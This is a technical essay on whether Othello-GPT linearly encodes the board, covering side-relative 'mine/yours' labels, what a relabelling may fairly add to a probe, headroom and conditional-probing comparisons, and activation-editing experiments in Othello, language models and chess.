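Othello-GPT is also evidence against the claim that networks compute the XOR of every pair of features they store. Colour is the XOR of ownership and turn parity, and it is not linearly readable, even though ownership is linearly encoded and turn parity almost certainly is at the input. The network adds a separate learned vector there for each of the 59 positions. With 512 dimensions, a weighted sum can separate the odd positions from the even ones unless the vectors happen to be linearly dependent.

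Later theoretical work makes Marks's positive results less surprising. Hänni and colleagues proved that one sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of inputs linearly readable to within a small error, provided that few inputs are active at once. If the inputs themselves are still linearly readable, the formula above implies that their XORs are too. The result for the shuffled LLaMA is consistent with this, because the theorem is about reading directly from the neurons of a single wide layer, a much more favourable setting than a residual stream after many shuffled layers.

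Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs. For each pair, the hidden neurons fell into four classes according to the signs of their weights on the two inputs. Different weighted sums of these classes give different logical functions, including XOR. With the approximate neuron outputs that Newgas lists, reading one input takes class weights no larger than 4, while reading the XOR takes a weight of about 13. Larger weights amplify noise, and probe training often penalises them, so a probe will tend to learn the single input rather than the XOR when both fit its labels.

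Marks's activations show a similar difference in strength. They varied most along the direction for "not" and third most along the direction for "Alice", while the XOR of the two became visible only from about the sixth direction onwards. Shah replied that this should be expected, since a model gains less from such derived features than from basic ones and will devote less capacity to them.

This difference in strength affects how well a probe transfers to new data. Colour and ownership always agree when black is to move, so a probe trained on those positions would use the directions for both if the network stored both. They disagree when white is to move, so if the two directions were equally strong, their contributions would cancel and the probe would do no better than chance. Nanda's black-to-move probe worked fairly well on white's turns once he swapped its answers, so the network can't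 store colour as strongly as ownership. But if colour were stored at half the strength of ownership, the probe would still keep 60% of its margin, so the failure of the colour probes trained on all moves is better evidence that colour is missing than the transfer test is.

The same thing can happen with any variable that stays constant in the training data. Marks found that a probe for true and false statements generalized well from "Alice" to "Bob", but less well from affirmative statements to negated ones. Negation plays the same role in the algebra here as turn parity.

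### The rule for numbers

Relabelling can also change the verdict when no second variable is involved. Suppose a linear probe reads a number $y$, so that $y \approx w \cdot h + b$. Then for any constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$\alpha y + \beta \approx (\alpha w)\cdot h + (\alpha b + \beta)$$

The right-hand side is another linear probe, and unless $\alpha$ is zero it explains the same share of the variance ($R^2$). A change of this form is called affine. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is affine, so a network that linearly encodes temperature in one scale also linearly encodes it in the other. For a label with two values, such as mine and yours, an affine change can only rename or swap them.

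No other change is safe in general. If the activation depends on $y$ only through $h = y\,v + \text{noise}$, then weighted sums of it can produce affine functions of $y$ and nothing else. A probe for $y^2$ or $\log y$ has to make do with the best straight-line approximation. How bad that is depends on the range of the data, as these values for a noiseless encoding show:

| Stored linearly | Probe's target | Spread of the data | Best possible $R^2$ |
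|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | $y^2$ | $y$ uniform from −1 to 1 | 0 |
| $y$ | $y^2$ | $y$ uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.94 |
| $y$ | $\log y$ | $y$ uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.75 |
| $\log y$ | $y$ | $\log y$ uniform, $y$ from 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.37 |

In the first row, a linear probe for $y^2$ scores zero even though the network encodes $y$ perfectly, because positive and negative values have the same square. The Othello probe fails in the same way, because the two ways of being black cancel. In the second row, where all the numbers are positive, changing the target from $y$ to $y^2$ barely lowers the score. A researcher who tested only positive numbers could conclude that the network encodes both $y$ and $y^2$ linearly, although it stores only $y$.

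A probe with a yes-or-no target can fail to show whether a network stores a distance or its square. If the network stores the square, a linear classifier can still tell whether the distance is more than 5 metres by checking whether the square is more than 25. Any change that preserves the order of the values leaves such a threshold readable. Only a probe that predicts the number itself can reveal which scale the network uses. The same choice between a distance and its square arises when researchers measure distances between words in a sentence.

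In Wattenberg's gravity example, a neuron holds the squared distance $r^2$, but probing for $r$ instead would make little difference. For distances spread evenly between 1 and 10, a linear probe on $r^2$ could still explain about 96% of the variance in $r$, so most researchers would probably call it a success.

Squared distance isn't the only natural choice either. Taking logarithms turns Newton's law for the force between two masses, $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$, into a sum:

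$$\log F = \log G + \log m_1 + \log m_2 - 2\log r$$

A network whose layers work by adding vectors might well represent distance as a logarithm. A linear probe can then read squared distance as easily as distance in this logarithmic form, because $\log r^2 = 2\log r$.

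## Does a side-relative label do the probe's work for it?

A linear probe cannot compute colour from ownership and turn parity, because that takes a multiplication. But the researchers whose probes succeeded also used a multiplication, since they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" by multiplying its colour by the turn parity, $m = c \cdot p$. A sceptic could object that they never found a linear representation of the board, and only moved the nonlinear step into the labels, where it isn't counted as part of the probe.

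The algebra supports the sceptic up to a point. Suppose a relative probe has weights $w$ with $w \cdot h \approx m$. Multiplying both sides by $p$ gives

$$p\,(w \cdot h) \approx c$$

So a relative probe amounts to a colour probe whose sign depends on parity. It uses the weights $w$ when black is to move and $-w$ when white is, and it gets a disc's colour right exactly when the relative probe gets its owner right. No single weighted sum of the activation can do this. Adding parity $p$ as an extra input to a linear probe would not help either, since the probe could only add a multiple of $p$ to its score. Flipping the sign requires multiplying the score by $p$, and the relative labels supply that multiplication.

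Lee and colleagues and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) both raise the old worry that a powerful probe computes the answer itself. Linear probes were supposed to remove this problem, but relabelling could bring it back in a new form. Limiting the probe's size would not prevent this, because the extra computation happens outside the probe.

### How a relabelling can cheat

Let $y$ be the state of interest, coded as +1 or −1, and let $s$ be the side information that turns it into a new target $y \cdot s$. In the extreme case, $s$ is the state itself, so $y \cdot s = y^2 = 1$ for every input. A probe on any network, even an untrained one, can predict this constant perfectly. The experimenter can then multiply the probe's output by $s$ and claim that the probe has recovered the state.

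A majority-class baseline would expose that trick, but other misleading relabelings keep both labels in the target. An Othello disc starts as the colour of the player who placed it and changes colour each time it flips. Let $s$ be +1 if the disc has flipped an even number of times and −1 if the number is odd. The new target $c \cdot s$ is then the colour of the player who placed the disc. A probe for this target would succeed on a network that recorded only who had played where and computed no flips, even though flips are the hard part of tracking an Othello board.

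An experimenter who chooses $s$ after looking at the activations can make a linear probe perfectly accurate on any network. They can pick random weights $w$ and set $s = y \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w \cdot h)$. The new target is then $\mathrm{sign}(w \cdot h)$, which is exactly what a probe with weights $w$ outputs.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result about causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a given algorithm by translating its activations into the algorithm's variables, changing the values of those variables, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the translation may be any function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. In one experiment, nonlinear translations perfectly matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for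 finding the indirect object of a sentence, a task those models could not do. Restricting the translation to linear functions avoids this result. A relabelling is also a kind of translation, so it needs restrictions too.

### What a fair relabelling requires

The example with the flip count shows that we must be able to get the side information without doing the computation that the probe is meant to detect. The example with random weights shows that we must fix the rule for $s$ in advance. The rule can use the input, but not the activations or which labels the probe gets right.

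The side information should also be the same for every square. If each square has its own $s$, a board with 34 discs comes with 34 bits of side information, which is enough to write down the colour of every disc. If all squares share one value, then for the colours $B$ of all the discs and any other information $O$,

$$I(B; s \mid O) \le H(s) \le 1 \text{ bit}$$

Here $I$ is the information that $s$ adds about the board once $O$ is known, and $H(s)$ is the information in $s$. One shared bit can therefore add at most one bit of information about the whole board, no matter how it is combined with other facts.

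Finally, $s$ should contain no information about the state by itself, and it should add none to what simple features of the input already provide. Whether a disc has flipped an odd number of times may be only weakly related to its colour, but it determines the colour once we also know which player placed the disc. The test therefore has to include those simple features. If $s$ adds nothing to them, any success beyond what they allow must come from the activations.

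### Turn parity as side information

Turn parity is one bit for the whole board, and it can't do the work of computing flips. For any two discs $i$ and $j$,

$$c_i c_j = (m_i p)(m_j p) = m_i m_j$$

so two discs match under the relative labels exactly when they match under the absolute ones. When a move captures three discs, those three change sides relative to the discs around them in either description, and the network has to work out which three. If we know which discs match, the only thing left to settle is which of the two groups is black. That is all parity contributes.

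Parity is also easy to compute, because it only requires counting the moves. Nanda and colleagues labelled discs strictly by odd and even moves, while Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, used the player who was really about to move. Othello-GPT's move lists do not mark passes, which come mostly late in the game, so finding the true turn sometimes requires knowing the board. Parity ignores passes, so after a pass it gives every disc the wrong owner. If the network follows the true turn, these wrong labels may explain part of the drop in accuracy that Nanda and colleagues saw towards the end of games.

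Parity alone allows a slightly better guess about colour than chance, because the player who has just moved usually owns more discs. As worked out above, this adds one or two points of accuracy, compared with a gain of about 25 points from the relabelling.

The Othello result is weakest on the requirement that the rule be fixed in advance, since Nanda thought of the relative labels only after looking inside the network. This should not worry us much, because the rule has no parameters he could have fitted to the activations, and the symmetry between the two players justifies it regardless of how well any probe performs. The rule also worked in the separate network that Hazineh and colleagues trained, where linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75.8%, while those for mine and yours reached 99.5%.

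Black and white labels identify a disc by reference to a player, just as mine and yours do, so the objection is also wrong to treat only the second pair as constructed. "Black" is the name of the player who moved first, while "mine" refers to the player who moves next. The network's input contains no colours. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes it as a list of squares such as D3 and E3. If the rules gave white the first move, the same list of squares would produce the same activations and the same relative labels, but every black and white label would swap.

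### Does the network have the missing bit?

The experimenter needs parity to write the training labels, but the network also encodes it. Baldwin trained a network of the same design on 5 million random games, then trained linear probes to predict which colour would move next. The probes quickly exceeded 99% accuracy. One could therefore recover the colours from the activations alone by multiplying the predictions of two linear probes, one for ownership and one for the turn. Passes are rare, so the 99% score doesn't show whether the network tracks the true turn or only counts moves.

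Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) add evidence in *From States to Dynamics*, where they sorted illegal moves by the rule each one breaks. Some land on an occupied square, some capture nothing, and some would have been legal on the opponent's turn. Linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations after layer 5 could tell all of these from legal moves. A move that is legal only for the opponent differs from a legal one only in whose turn it is, so the activations must already reflect the turn without the experimenter adding it.

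A probe can also succeed without relabelling. Nanda trained one only on positions with black to move, and it succeeded with the plain labels black, white and empty. Sorting the positions by turn does use parity, but it only removes positions from the data. It adds no information about any particular disc, and the remaining labels contain no multiplication because $p$ is 1 throughout. The linear structure that the probe found in those positions must have been there already.

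A relative probe does not seem to piece ownership together from many scattered hints. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that a linear probe after layer 5 identified squares with 99.4% accuracy. The researchers then removed the two directions the probe used for each square from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was 33%, which they take to be chance for three labels. That figure is odd, since always giving the most common answer should score higher on ordinary positions. Still, if ownership had been spread over many separate hints, the second probe should have found a good deal of it.

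### How much of the score comes without flips

These arguments all imply that parity shouldn't be able to account for the probe's accuracy. The obvious test is to probe an untrained network with relative labels. The scores Nanda and colleagues give for an untrained network don't help, because they are lower than a constant guess would score. Garg published a better comparison in October 2026.

The method places a probe's score between two reference points. Let $T$ be the target, $O$ a restricted description of the input that leaves out the computation of interest, and $I$ the full input. The floor $F$ and the ceiling $C$ are

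$$F = 1 - \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad C = 1 - \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

Each is the share of the target's variance that the best possible predictor could explain, using only $O$ for the floor and all of $I$ for the ceiling. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom. If a probe on the activations explains a share $R$ of the variance, the fraction of the headroom that it recovers is

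$$\frac{R - F}{C - F}$$

A probe scores 0 if it only matches the floor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and a negative value if it falls below the floor. For Othello, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance, and the ceiling is exactly 100% because the moves determine the board.

Garg took the network that Li and colleagues had released and sampled eight positions from each of 1,000 random games. To estimate the floor, he trained several kinds of classifier on descriptions of the moves, without using the network, and kept the kind that did best on validation games. The simplest description contained only the move number and the location of the square. The next added whether anyone had played on the square in the last four moves, which player it was, and how far the square was from the latest move. The most detailed also included who had placed the disc and how long ago. None of the descriptions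 simulated flips, so the most detailed one effectively describes the board as if discs never changed colour.

| Percentage of squares correct | Black/white/empty | Mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: move number and square | 62 | 62 |
| Floor: recent moves added | 66 | 66 |
| Floor: who placed each disc added | 80 | 81 |
| Linear probe on Othello-GPT | 74 | 99 |
| Headroom recovered above the highest floor | −30 | 92 |

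Switching to relative labels hardly makes the board easier to predict from the move descriptions, as it should if the labels themselves explained the probe's success. It raises the highest floor by one point, from 80% to 81%, and leaves the others unchanged. Under either labelling, even the richest description gives the right answer for only about 65% of the occupied squares, because it leaves out the flips. The linear probe for relative labels recovers 92% of what remains, so the activations must contain the results of the flips.

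The absolute probe looks worse here than it did beside the majority-class baseline, because its 74% is lower than a classifier can reach using only who placed each disc. This comparison is slightly unfair, since the probe was linear and the best classifier for the floor was a set of decision trees, which can multiply features. When Garg computed the floor with linear classifiers only, it was 76% for absolute labels and 80% for relative ones. The probe then recovered −7% of the headroom for absolute labels and 93% for relative ones.

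Relabelling raised a linear classifier's accuracy by about four points when its input was a list of who had placed each disc, and by 24 points, from 74.5% to 98.6%, when its input was the network's activations. So about a sixth of the improvement is available without any information about flips. The share may be smaller for other inputs, because Garg's list already recorded who placed each disc relative to the player about to move, which suits the relative labels.

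Garg states several limits. The fraction of headroom depends on what the restricted description includes. Adding a rule of thumb that approximated flips would raise the floor and lower the fraction, and a better classifier trained on the same restricted description might do the same. The probes had only about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than in the original studies, so their scores are lower bounds. This matters most for the nonlinear probe on absolute labels, which reached 89% and recovered 45% of the headroom, while Li and colleagues' version had reached 98%. The method is also correlational, so it doesn't test whether the network uses what the probe finds. These limits don't undermine the comparison between the two linear probes, though the exact figure of 92% is less reliable than the size of the gap.

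### Adding the activations to what is already known

Subtracting a floor from a probe's score can mislead if the activations and the simple features contain different parts of the answer. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this network would score worse than a probe on the words themselves, even though the network encodes the answer for the difficult cases.

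Their remedy is to train one probe on the baseline $B$ alone and another on the baseline together with the activation $\phi(X)$, and to take the difference:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;0])$$

The zero replaces the missing activation so that both probes have inputs of the same size. The comparison then measures only the information that the activation adds. When Hewitt and colleagues applied this method to the language model ELMo, the information about part of speech dropped from 0.22 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.20 in the second. Comparing separate probes had suggested a steeper drop, from 0.20 to 0.16. Much of that apparent loss was information that the words alone already supplied.

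Garg ran this test on Othello-GPT with linear probes throughout and the richest description of the moves as the baseline:

| Percentage of squares correct | Black/white/empty | Mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Move description alone | 76.8 | 80.8 |
| Move description and activation | 76.7 | 98.9 |
| Gain | −0.1 | 18.0 |

Given the list of who placed each disc, the activation adds nothing to a linear probe for absolute colour but adds 18 points for relative colour. The two methods agree here but can give different results when the data change. In another of Garg's experiments, new data roughly halved the conditional gain for a network trained to combine the results of several studies. The headroom, which is the most the network could have gained, had also halved, so the network was recovering about the same share of it. Conditional probing doesn't measure this maximum, so it can't distinguish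 a worse network from less informative data.

Hewitt and colleagues' measure of usable information also gives a useful way to state the sceptic's complaint. It counts only what a chosen family of probes can extract, whereas ordinary mutual information puts no limit on decoding and so treats an encrypted document as just as informative about its topic as the readable version. They regard the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the network arranges its information. In these terms, relative labels enlarge the family from weighted sums to weighted sums whose sign depends on the turn, which acts as a one-bit decryption key. Applied to the list of who placed each disc, the larger family gets only 80.8% of the squares right, so knowing the turn isn't enough to recover the board.

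### What the objection gets right

The sceptic is right that converting between ownership and colour requires multiplying by turn parity, and there is no sign that Othello-GPT does this. The network may represent both ownership and turn parity without ever computing colour. Othello-GPT linearly encodes the board as the player to move would describe it, but the relative probe's success is no evidence that the network ever computes which discs are black.

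Networks do not necessarily avoid absolute colour. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), linear probes on chess-playing language models used absolute labels and did about as well as earlier probes with side-relative labels. Chess pieces keep their colour for the whole game, which may make absolute colour easier for a network to store.

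## Does the network use the relabelled variable?

A linear probe can read the owner of almost every disc from Othello-GPT's activations, but this doesn't show that the network uses ownership to predict moves. Hazineh and colleagues trained a one-layer network that apparently doesn't. It predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty" about as well as from the first layer of their eight-layer network. But when the researchers changed the encoded board inside the one-layer network, its predictions did not change to match.

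Othello suits this kind of test because the rules determine the expected result. Researchers can edit an activation so that it represents one disc as belonging to the other player, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. The network should then predict the moves that are legal on the edited board if it uses its internal board, but its predictions should not change if it predicts moves in some other way.

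### Editing through the nonlinear probe

Li and colleagues ran the first such test with their nonlinear probe for black, white and empty. Ordinary training adjusts a probe's weights to reduce its loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how far its answers are from the correct labels. For the edit, they kept the weights fixed, replaced the correct board with an altered board $B'$, and adjusted the activation instead:

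$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probe and $\alpha$ is the step size. After several steps, the probe classifies the chosen disc as the other colour.

The researchers edited only the activation at the latest move, but they had to repeat the edit after several layers because later layers also take in information from earlier moves, which still reflects the original board. In one example, an edit changed the colour of the disc on C4 and the next layer changed it back. The new colour lasted only when they edited the later layers too. Their best results came from editing five layers, starting with the fourth.

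Each edit was scored by comparing the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's top predictions. The error is the number of illegal moves among these predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them, so every wrong prediction counts twice. In 1,000 cases where legal play could produce the edited board, the average error was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases where no legal game could produce the edited board, the average error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorization can't easily explain the second result, because those boards never appeared in training.

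### Adding a single vector

In his first post, Nanda used a much simpler method. He took the activation after layer 4, measured its component along the probe's mine-versus-yours direction for one square, and reversed the sign of that component. This worked on the first attempt, though later edits needed some tuning of their strength, and one that failed after layer 4 worked after layer 3. He called the edits the weakest part of his investigation because he had only a handful of cases and no benchmark.

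Nanda and colleagues then repeated the 1,000-case test with a plain vector addition:

$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

Here $p$ is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. The intervention adds the "mine" vector to the residual stream at every layer to flip an opponent's disc, or the "empty" vector to erase a disc.

The researchers ran two further tests. In one, they picked a disc that the latest move had captured and subtracted the probe's "flipped" direction for it, which should undo the capture. In the other, they edited only positions after move 30. The table gives the average errors.

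| Edit | No edit | Nonlinear probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Subtract "flipped" | 1.686 | – | 0.486 |
| Edit after move 30 | 1.988 | – | 0.112 |

An average error of 0.10 means about one wrong move in every 20 positions. Subtracting "flipped" removes only 71% of the errors, compared with 96% for changing the owner directly. Perhaps the activations already hold the disc's new owner by then, so deleting the record of the capture doesn't remove that information.

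From about move 30, the network often has all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board, which casts doubt on whether it derives the moves from the board. But edits to its representation of the board still work in the late-game test, so that representation must affect the final predictions. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways to find legal moves. Late in the game, simpler rules in the early layers may give a first answer that later layers refine using the board.

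### Why the scores do not settle the dispute

The two methods are about equally good at flipping discs. Their errors of 0.12 and 0.10 correspond to about 60 and 50 wrong moves in 1,000 positions, a difference that could easily be chance. The linear method is clearly better at erasing discs, but this doesn't show whether the network stores owners or colours, because an empty square is empty under both sets of labels and linear probes could always read it.

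The nonlinear edit would also succeed on a network that stores only ownership and turn parity. Suppose the nonlinear probe reads ownership as $\hat m = w_m \cdot x$ and parity as $\hat p = w_p \cdot x$, and multiplies them to get the colour. The direction that changes its answer fastest is then

$$\frac{\partial(\hat m \hat p)}{\partial x} = \hat p\,w_m + \hat m\,w_p$$

The first term points along the ownership direction, with a sign that depends on whose turn it is. Gradient descent through this probe therefore finds the linear edit automatically and reverses it on alternate moves. The second term changes the turn signal, which probably matters less once the network has computed most of the board. Li and colleagues took their successful edits as evidence that the network uses the board the probe had found. They were right, but the edits could not show that the board's encoding was nonlinear.

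Similarly, the success of the linear edit shows that later layers respond to the ownership direction, but not that they extract it with a weighted sum, since each of those layers contains an MLP that can compute something more complicated. One point in favour of the linear account is that the edit needs only one fixed vector for each square and label, whereas gradient descent must compute a new change for every activation.

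### Does the edit change the owner or the colour?

A sharper test would add the same vector, such as the "mine" vector for D3, on odd and even moves. If the network uses ownership, it should then treat the disc on D3 as black when black is to move and as white when white is to move. If the network uses colour, and the vector happens to encode "black", it should treat the disc as black in both cases.

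Nobody seems to have published the test in this form, but the results from Nanda and colleagues come close to it. They used one set of "mine" and "yours" vectors for all moves, so changing a white disc to black meant adding the "mine" vector on odd moves and the "yours" vector on even ones. If these vectors had encoded colours, the edits would have pushed the wrong way on every second move. With half the positions left at the no-edit error of 2.723, the average error would have been at least about 1.4. The actual average was 0.10, so fewer than 4% of the positions could have failed like this. The vectors must therefore change the disc's owner, unless nearly all of the 1,000 positions had the same player to move.

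*Tensor Product Representation Probes* (2026) reports a similar experiment on 1,000 held-out positions, with labels for the current player and the opponent. Edits with linear probes brought the errors close to zero, even when the researchers changed several squares at once. They tried ten strengths for each edit in every test position, which makes success easier than using one fixed strength. But all ten strengths were positive, so trying them could not have corrected for a vector that pointed the wrong way on half the moves.

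The same researchers also trained a more constrained probe, which learns one vector per square and one vector per label and combines them to read the board. To edit a disc, they replaced the "current player" vector with the "opponent" vector for its square. This worked about as well as the ordinary linear edit. The network therefore seems to represent the distinction between mine and yours in the same way across the whole board, rather than using 64 unrelated directions.

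Baldwin left the discs alone and edited the turn. In a position with white to move, he added the direction for "black to play" after layer 1. The probes for mine and yours showed no immediate change, but over the middle layers the encoded board shifted towards the ownership labels for the new turn. The network then gave high probability to nearly the right set of moves, plus two illegal ones. The encoded board also contained mistakes, so the edit did not cleanly reverse every owner. Across many positions, such edits worked consistently except in the first several moves of a game. We would expect these results if the network uses the turn to compute ownership. The colours of discs already on the board don't depend on who moves next, so if the network tracked colours, changing the turn should not change its encoded board.

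Baldwin also replaced the entire activation at the latest move. He calculated the new one only from a list of which squares were mine, yours and empty, by running the linear probe backwards with a pseudo-inverse (the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none). The network's predictions were then close to the legal moves for the new board. The systematic version of this test paired every stage of one game with every stage of another, so about half of the edits must have put a board with black to move into a sequence with white to move, or the reverse. The results support the ownership account less firmly than they could, because he reports the prediction errors by layer rather than by turn, and they come from only two games.

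The neurons that read the board provide further evidence. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* trained a small decision tree to predict each neuron's activity from the owner of each square ("mine" or "yours"), the latest move and the discs it had flipped, but not whose turn it was. In layer 5 (the sixth layer, because numbering starts at zero), the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A tree without the turn as an input could not do this for a neuron that responded to black discs, because the same black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next.

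Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as an empty square next to a line of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the far end. To test whether the network relies on them, the researchers set the neurons for one pattern to zero. For squares outside the central sixteen, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern. This happened in only 0.76% of control positions, where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons matter, but most moves kept more than 1% of their probability, so the network must have other ways to recognise legal moves.

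### Which layers use the board

The effect of an edit depends on which layer it changes. Hazineh and colleagues took two possible moves from the same position, ran the network on the second, and edited a single layer's activation to encode the board that the first would have produced. If the network used that layer's board, its output scores should resemble those for the first move. Over 50 games, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, although linear probes read the board there with 99.5% accuracy.

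The same probe accuracy can therefore go with a large effect on the output or none. The failure in the last layer makes sense because only the output matrix comes after it. That matrix alone can't compute whether one square is empty, another holds an opponent's disc and a third holds one's own, so a board that first appears in the last layer comes too late to determine which moves are legal. This probably also explains the result for the one-layer network, whose board is readable only after its single layer, when no layers remain to use it. Networks with four layers and one attention head behaved much like the full-sized one.

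Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network relies on simpler statistics late in the game, while Nanda and colleagues found that edits after move 30 work almost as well as earlier ones. The two results are compatible. Nanda and colleagues edited every layer, and they note that edits need to cover enough layers to change the predictions, perhaps because later layers still use older information or undo the change. A failed single-layer edit may therefore show only that the network can recover from it.

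Baldwin's whole-board edits also worked best after layers 4 and 5, although his probes were most accurate after layer 6. With some tuning, he found single-layer edits that worked nearly perfectly on individual positions. In one failed edit, he turned the disc on A1 from white to black. This should not have affected the legal moves, but the network lowered the probability of B4. The directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, so the edit had also turned B2 black, and the network's predictions were correct for that board.

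### Edits that work through a dormant path

An edit can change a network's output as expected even if the edited direction plays no part in its normal computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this for subspace patching, a method that copies part of an activation from one run into another. If $a$ is the activation in the current run, $a'$ is the activation in the other run and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

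$$a + (v\cdot a' - v\cdot a)\,v$$

Their smallest example is a network that returns its input unchanged. It turns the input $x$ into three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and computes the output as $0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The first hidden value carries the input but has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero in normal use, so the output then comes entirely from the third.

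Now patch from a run with input $x'$ along the direction halfway between the first two values, $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The hidden values become

$$\left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right)$$

and the output is $2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$. The patch has the same effect as replacing the third value, although it never touches it. The disconnected value supplies the information about the input, and the dormant one carries it to the output.

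They also found this in the language model GPT-2 Small. They gave it unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John hands something over, so that the next word should be "Mary". They searched one MLP's hidden layer for a direction that would make the model choose the wrong name. Patching along the best direction reduced its preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP slightly increased the preference. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction found in the residual stream passed the same check much better, with reductions of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. (Reductions above 100% mean that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.)

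Sutter and colleagues mention counterarguments to the claim that such cases are illusions, including one by Wu and colleagues from 2024. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their small example are artificial. If we describe the same three hidden values with rotated axes, the "illusory" direction becomes the one the network uses. Their argument rests on the real models, where the axes can't be rotated this way without mixing the values of separate components.

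The Othello edits are less exposed to this problem, partly because they change the residual stream, which feeds every later layer. By contrast, the hidden layer of a GPT-2 MLP has 3,072 values that feed into only 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected from the output. The Othello directions also come from probes trained to predict the board, whereas Makelov and colleagues searched for directions that changed the output. A dormant direction hardly varies from one position to the next, so it doesn't help a probe predict the board, and training would probably give it little weight. A search for effects on the output would favor it.

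A dormant path would also have to do more in Othello than in the GPT-2 task, where it only has to swap one name for another. It would have to combine the edited disc with the discs around it and produce the correct new set of legal moves, for any square on the board. An unused path with that ability seems unlikely, but nobody appears to have checked directly by splitting the Othello directions into connected and disconnected parts.

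Alternatively, the network may hold two copies of the board, and the probe may read the one the network doesn't use. The uniqueness test described earlier counts against this, because a new probe scored only 33% after the researchers removed the first probe's directions. But the new probe was also linear, so it would have missed a nonlinear copy, and the test covered only one layer. The oddly low score may also mean that the new probe failed to train, in which case it isn't evidence about a second copy. Finally, the researchers did not run the rest of the network on the activations without the first probe's directions, so the test measures what a probe can read, not what the network uses.

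### Translations that fit any network

The theorem by Sutter and colleagues, described earlier, raises a more general objection. It implies that interventions can succeed on almost any network if the translation is unrestricted. In one of their tests, a network has to decide whether two pairs of vectors are the same type, with the vectors equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With a complex enough translation, interventions on randomly initialised networks matched the chosen algorithm more than 80% of the time. The theorem only guarantees that such a translation exists, which they describe as a form of extreme overfitting. The translation may not work on new inputs or be learnable from limited data.

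This affects the edits by Li and colleagues more than the linear ones, because their translation was nonlinear. But their probe had only one hidden layer and got about a quarter of the squares wrong on an untrained network, so it was far more limited than the translations the theorem allows. They also trained it on board positions and only afterwards checked how the edits changed the predicted moves, whereas Sutter and colleagues trained their translations directly to make the interventions succeed.

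In their experiments on a language model with 410 million parameters, complex translations worked at every stage of training, and even before it began. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success rose roughly in step with the model's ability at the task. A successful linear edit is therefore better evidence than a successful complex one that the network has learned something. Linearity doesn't rule out dormant paths, however, since every patch that Makelov and colleagues tested was linear.

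The relative labels make the Othello translation depend on the turn, which arguably makes it nonlinear. But the turn only sets one sign for the whole board, so the translation has almost no freedom to fit an arbitrary algorithm.

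## Does the result hold in other Othello models, chess and Go?

Most of the evidence for a relative encoding comes from one network, which Li and colleagues trained on random Othello games. The encoding might be specific to that network, to random play or to Othello. Researchers have since probed networks that differ in size, training games and rules.

### Othello networks with other sizes and rules

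The result seems to depend little on network size. Hazineh and colleagues found a linear representation of the board even in their one-layer network, although that network didn't appear to use it. Baldwin used a quarter as many training games as Li and colleagues, and his linear probes with relative labels still classified over 97% of squares correctly after each of the last four layers. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) covers seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, T5 and Qwen2.5, and reports further evidence that such models learn the board. That evidence supports the claim that the models represent the board more than it supports any particular choice of labels.

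Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained eight-layer networks on Othello variants with different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a captured line. In another, captured discs leave the board, and a player may move next to any of their own discs. Linear probes that classified each square as mine, yours or empty worked in every variant, though less well in early layers and in networks trained on two games at once.

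In those mixed networks, the researchers used a probe trained on one game to edit the board of the other. The edits worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probe. This was true even for standard Othello and the variant with disappearing discs, though the cosine similarity between their probe directions was only about 0.67.

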